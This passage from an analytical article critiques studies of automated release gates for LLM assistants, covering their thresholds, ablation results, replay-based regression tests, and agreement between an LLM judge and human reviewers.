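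The seeded test was also easy in part, because a prompt that fails on every ticket would be obvious after five tickets. For the biased prompt on IT tickets, the percentages correspond to 4 violations in 60 results before the change and 5 in 59 after it. A gate that fails a candidate over one extra violation would often reject an unchanged prompt too. Maiorano put no harmless revisions through the gate, so a gate that rejected everything would have had the same perfect record, and the test did not measure how often this one would block a harmless revision.

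It is also unclear how the hard rule worked in practice. If any violation blocks a release, the existing prompts should have failed too, since they had two violations on one set and four on the other. The gate compared each candidate with the latest baseline, which suggests that it allowed violations already present in that baseline.

Passing such a comparison proves only that the candidate is not much worse than the version before it. The existing prompts completed the whole workflow correctly for 27% of customer support tickets and 33% of IT tickets. Small losses can also add up. If a gate allows compliance to fall by two points per release and each new version becomes the baseline, compliance can drop from 97% to 87% over five releases without any of them failing the gate. Setting an absolute minimum prevents this, as does also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version.

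Comparing two prompts also cannot show whether the task needs a language model. Maiorano tested a simple text classifier that counts the words in a ticket and gives more weight to unusual ones. It chose the right queue for 50% of customer support tickets, compared with 29% for the language model, and for 88% of IT tickets, compared with about 40%. The classifier had learned from labeled tickets, while the language model had only its instructions, and the classifier could not determine whether to escalate a ticket. But a company with thousands of labeled tickets would do better using the classifier to choose the queue.

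### Five thresholds and three verdicts

Maiorano built a self-testing gate for a marketing analytics assistant made of eight cooperating agents that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whenever a developer merged a change, the gate put a bank of questions to the new build in staging, a test environment that resembles production, and calculated five measures. It did not combine them into an overall score, so speed could not make up for poor safety.

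| Measure | Needed for PROMOTE | ROLLBACK if below |
|---|---|---|
| Task success: answers the request, with no detected fault | 80% | 56% |
| Context: remembers earlier turns of a research conversation | 90% | 63% |
| Safety tests passed | 95% | 66.5% |
| Evidence coverage: cites a source when the task needs one | 80% | 56% |
| p95 latency | Under 15 seconds | – |

The gate returns PROMOTE if the build meets all five thresholds and ROLLBACK if any measure falls below 70% of its threshold. If the build misses a threshold but no measure falls that low, the gate returns HOLD, which sends the build to engineers for investigation. Despite its name, ROLLBACK rejects a build before release and does not return users to an earlier version.

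The published pseudocode wrongly applies the 70% rule to latency, where lower is better, so it would reject a build with a p95 latency of 8 seconds and promote one that took 20. The actual gate promoted a build at 8.0 seconds, so it did not behave this way, but a team that copies the pseudocode has to reverse the comparison for latency.

The rule is also most lenient on safety, where mistakes are most serious. A build that passes only 70% of its safety tests gets HOLD, the same verdict as one that passes 94%. The safety threshold allows 5 failures in 100, but ROLLBACK requires more than 33, nearly seven times as many. For task success, ROLLBACK requires only about twice the allowed number. HOLD still stops the release, but a busy engineer may take it for a minor problem. A team could instead give ROLLBACK to any build with more than twice the allowed failures, which would set the safety cutoff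 at 90%. For some failures, such as showing one customer another's data, a single case should trigger ROLLBACK.

### The results of 38 runs

The gate ran 38 times in four weeks, during which the developers made about 20 internal releases. It rejected the builds in the first two runs, when evidence coverage was 50%, and promoted the other 36. It never returned HOLD, so the study did not test that verdict.

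The two rejections may rest on very few questions. The only evidence coverage values Maiorano reports in the 38 runs are 50%, 86%, 90% and 100%, which could come from results such as 1 of 2, 6 of 7 and 9 of 10. If only two questions required a source, one missing citation made the difference between ROLLBACK and PROMOTE. Under the published pseudocode, a run with no questions that require a source scores 100%, which is the same error as ignoring a missing measure.

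The gate proposed in *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) would help here because it can return "inconclusive", as well as pass or fail, when a confidence interval shows that there are too few trials to decide. With one success in two trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 90%, so the verdict would be "inconclusive" and more trials would be needed. With ten successes in 20, the upper end would be about 70%, so the build would miss an 80% threshold. Maiorano's HOLD instead means that the measured result was slightly too low, even if the measurement was poor.

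The safety rate was 97.0% in all nine runs with 59 questions and 96.0% in all eight runs with 106 questions, so it never differed between builds tested on a question bank of the same size. The same few tests may have failed every time, or the calculation may have been insensitive to what the assistant did. Either way, these runs provide no evidence that the measure would detect a less safe build. Context preservation was 100% in every run, so it didn't distinguish between builds either.

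Maiorano then recalculated the verdicts with parts of the gate removed. Without evidence coverage, the gate would have promoted all 38 builds, including the two it had rejected. Removing the safety measure changed no verdicts. Task success and latency alone would have promoted every build, as would ordinary software tests. Maiorano concludes that evidence coverage was the main sign of a severe regression.

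That conclusion is partly circular. In the ablation, a build counts as a severe failure because the full gate rejected it, and the gate rejected it because of evidence coverage, so removing that measure was bound to let both builds through. Nobody independently judged how much harm the two builds would have done, or whether any of the 36 promoted builds had a serious fault. Maiorano notes that no promoted build later received a ROLLBACK, but those later decisions came from the same gate. Maiorano also explains the evidence threshold partly by its ability to separate these two builds from normal variation, so the fact that it catches them doesn't show that it would catch other failures.

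The median run took just under seven minutes, and each additional question added about six seconds. The largest bank, with 133 questions, took about 13 minutes. At that rate, the 700 questions needed in an earlier example to detect a three-point fall would take about 70 minutes if the gate asked them one after another. That is too slow to run on every merged change but reasonable for a nightly test, and asking questions in parallel would shorten the run.

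### Growing a test set from past failures

The question bank grew from 59 to 133 questions during the study. Developers added cases from their own use of the assistant, from failures the gate had found, and from attempts to invent new attacks. These additions should prevent the same mistake from returning unnoticed, but they also make results from different weeks hard to compare.

Over the 38 runs, task success declined and latency rose, and both trends were statistically significant. In the last five runs, p95 latency was between 13.8 and 14.6 seconds, close to the 15-second limit. Maiorano attributes both trends to harder questions, which is plausible, but a worsening assistant would have produced the same figures. The team could have distinguished between the two explanations by reporting results on the original 59 questions as well as the full bank. *Risk-based test framework for LLM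 features in regulated software* recommends including previously observed failures in a frozen question set like this.

It is often hard to turn a past failure into a repeatable test, because the model may not make the same mistake again. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) solves part of this problem by recording each call an agent makes to its model and tools. In one example, a customer asks to sell about $1,000 of stock, and the agent tries to sell 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The test replays the model's recorded mistake but runs the current version of the trading tool. The test fails with the old tool, which makes the sale, and passes once developers add a limit that blocks it. The result does not vary from run to run because the model's part is a recording.

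This worked for all six incidents that Chawla and Koul tried, though they wrote the incidents themselves and simulated the model. They also made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools, and the tests detected 51. No test built from the same recordings could have detected 110 of the 141 they missed, because the altered tool behaved identically on the recorded input. For example, a test built from a recording of a wrongful €500 refund will not detect that somebody has raised the refund limit from €100 to €200, because both limits block the refund. To detect that change, the team needs additional cases just above and below the limit.

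Automatically generated tests can even preserve a fault. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), researchers planted 60,780 faults in 145 past code changes, had language models write tests for the changed code, and accepted the tests without checking them. For 8.4% to 16.9% of the faults, the tests treated the faulty behavior as correct, so a test would fail if a developer later fixed the fault. Someone therefore has to confirm the correct outcome before an incident enters the question bank.

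A collection of failures also gives a distorted picture of ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compared two ways of predicting how OpenAI's models would misbehave after release. One used prompts on which earlier models had failed. The other took a random sample of recent conversations and had the new model write the next reply. When the frequency of a misbehavior changed by at least half, the prompts from past failures correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time. The random sample was right 92% of the time on comparable categories. A team therefore needs the past failures to check that old faults stay fixed, and the random sample to estimate how often users will meet a fault.

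### Agreement between the gate, an LLM judge and people

A gate can apply its rules consistently and still pass answers that people consider bad or fail answers they consider good. Maiorano examined this with 60 test cases, of which the gate had failed 20 and passed 40. Two people and an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assessed each answer without seeing the gate's result.

The judge agreed with the gate on 38 of the 60 cases, or 63.3%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since both accepted most answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

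κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The gate accepted 40 answers and the judge 44. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both accept about 48.9% of the cases and both reject 8.9%, so they would agree on 57.8%. Kappa is therefore (0.633 − 0.578) / (1 − 0.578), or 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The counts for the two people in the table below follow from their published agreement rates and kappas.

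| Assessor | Rejected among the 20 cases the gate failed | Rejected among the 40 cases the gate passed | Kappa with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 7 | 9 | 0.13 |
| First person | 6 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Second person | 2 | 4 | 0.00 |

Maiorano argues that the gate and the judge detect different faults. This convincingly explains part of the disagreement. The gate failed 16 of the 20 cases for slowness and the other four for faults in routing or in extracting the measurements. The judge evaluated only the answers, so it could not reject one for taking 20 seconds to arrive.

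The nine answers that the gate passed but the judge rejected are more worrying. Some were cut off, and others invented product features, gave a stock reply to a specific question or used the wrong language. These are ordinary assistant failures, and the task success measure should have caught them. Average task success over the 38 runs was 97.9%. If the 40 passing cases were typical, applying the judge's standard would reduce that to about 77%, below the threshold for promotion. The two people's standards would give about 85% and 90%.

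Those estimates are rough because they come from only 40 cases, which Maiorano selected to cover different categories of question. The judge is also from the same model family as the assistant and may share some of its blind spots. Even the two people agreed only moderately (kappa 0.36), and both rejected the same answer in just four cases. The study is too small to show whose standard is best, but it gives good reason to doubt that a 98% task success rate meant 98% of answers were satisfactory.

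### A stronger trial

Neither study followed a released product with outside customers. The harness used public datasets, and the marketing assistant had not yet launched. Neither provides evidence of how many harmful releases a gate stops or how many harmless ones it delays. In their work on Meta's analytics agent, She and Lin acknowledge the same gap. They measured how accurately a smaller test estimated the full score, but not whether it would have led to the right release decision.

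A stronger trial would fix the questions, thresholds and verdict rules in advance, then apply them to candidates whose quality other people judge. Part of the trial could use planted faults, as Maiorano did, but vary their size and include harmless changes to measure the false alarm rate, which both of Maiorano's studies lack. Bhardwaj suggests making small changes to an agent's prompt, tools, model and context, then counting how many the tests detect.

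Planted faults may not resemble real ones, so the trial would also have to follow actual releases, as Williams and colleagues did with GPT-5.4. They updated their method after the model's launch, but they fixed their predictions for 20 types of misbehavior before looking at the live measurements, so they could not adjust the test afterward to hide poor predictions. Their forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Their worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 for a fault that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000.

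The reviewers who judge the released versions should not know the gate's verdicts, and they should compare the old and new versions over the same period. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) shows why comparing one period with the next is difficult. The largest shift in reviewers' scores for an interviewing agent came seven weeks after the last recorded production release. The records were not enough to tell whether the release had taken time to show its full effect, someone had made an unrecorded change, or different people were using the agent.

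When a gate blocks a candidate, the team also can't learn from users whether blocking it was right. It could release a random few of the low-risk blocked candidates to employees or volunteers. For the rest, it could run a shadow test and have the same reviewers read the answers. The trial should also include a cheaper alternative, such as two experienced testers with an hour each, because a gate that catches no more than they do may not be worth maintaining.

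One company would need a long time to collect enough cases to measure a gate's detection rate. If 10 of its next 100 candidates are harmful and the gate stops eight of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. Several companies would have to apply the same rules and pool their results to produce a useful estimate.
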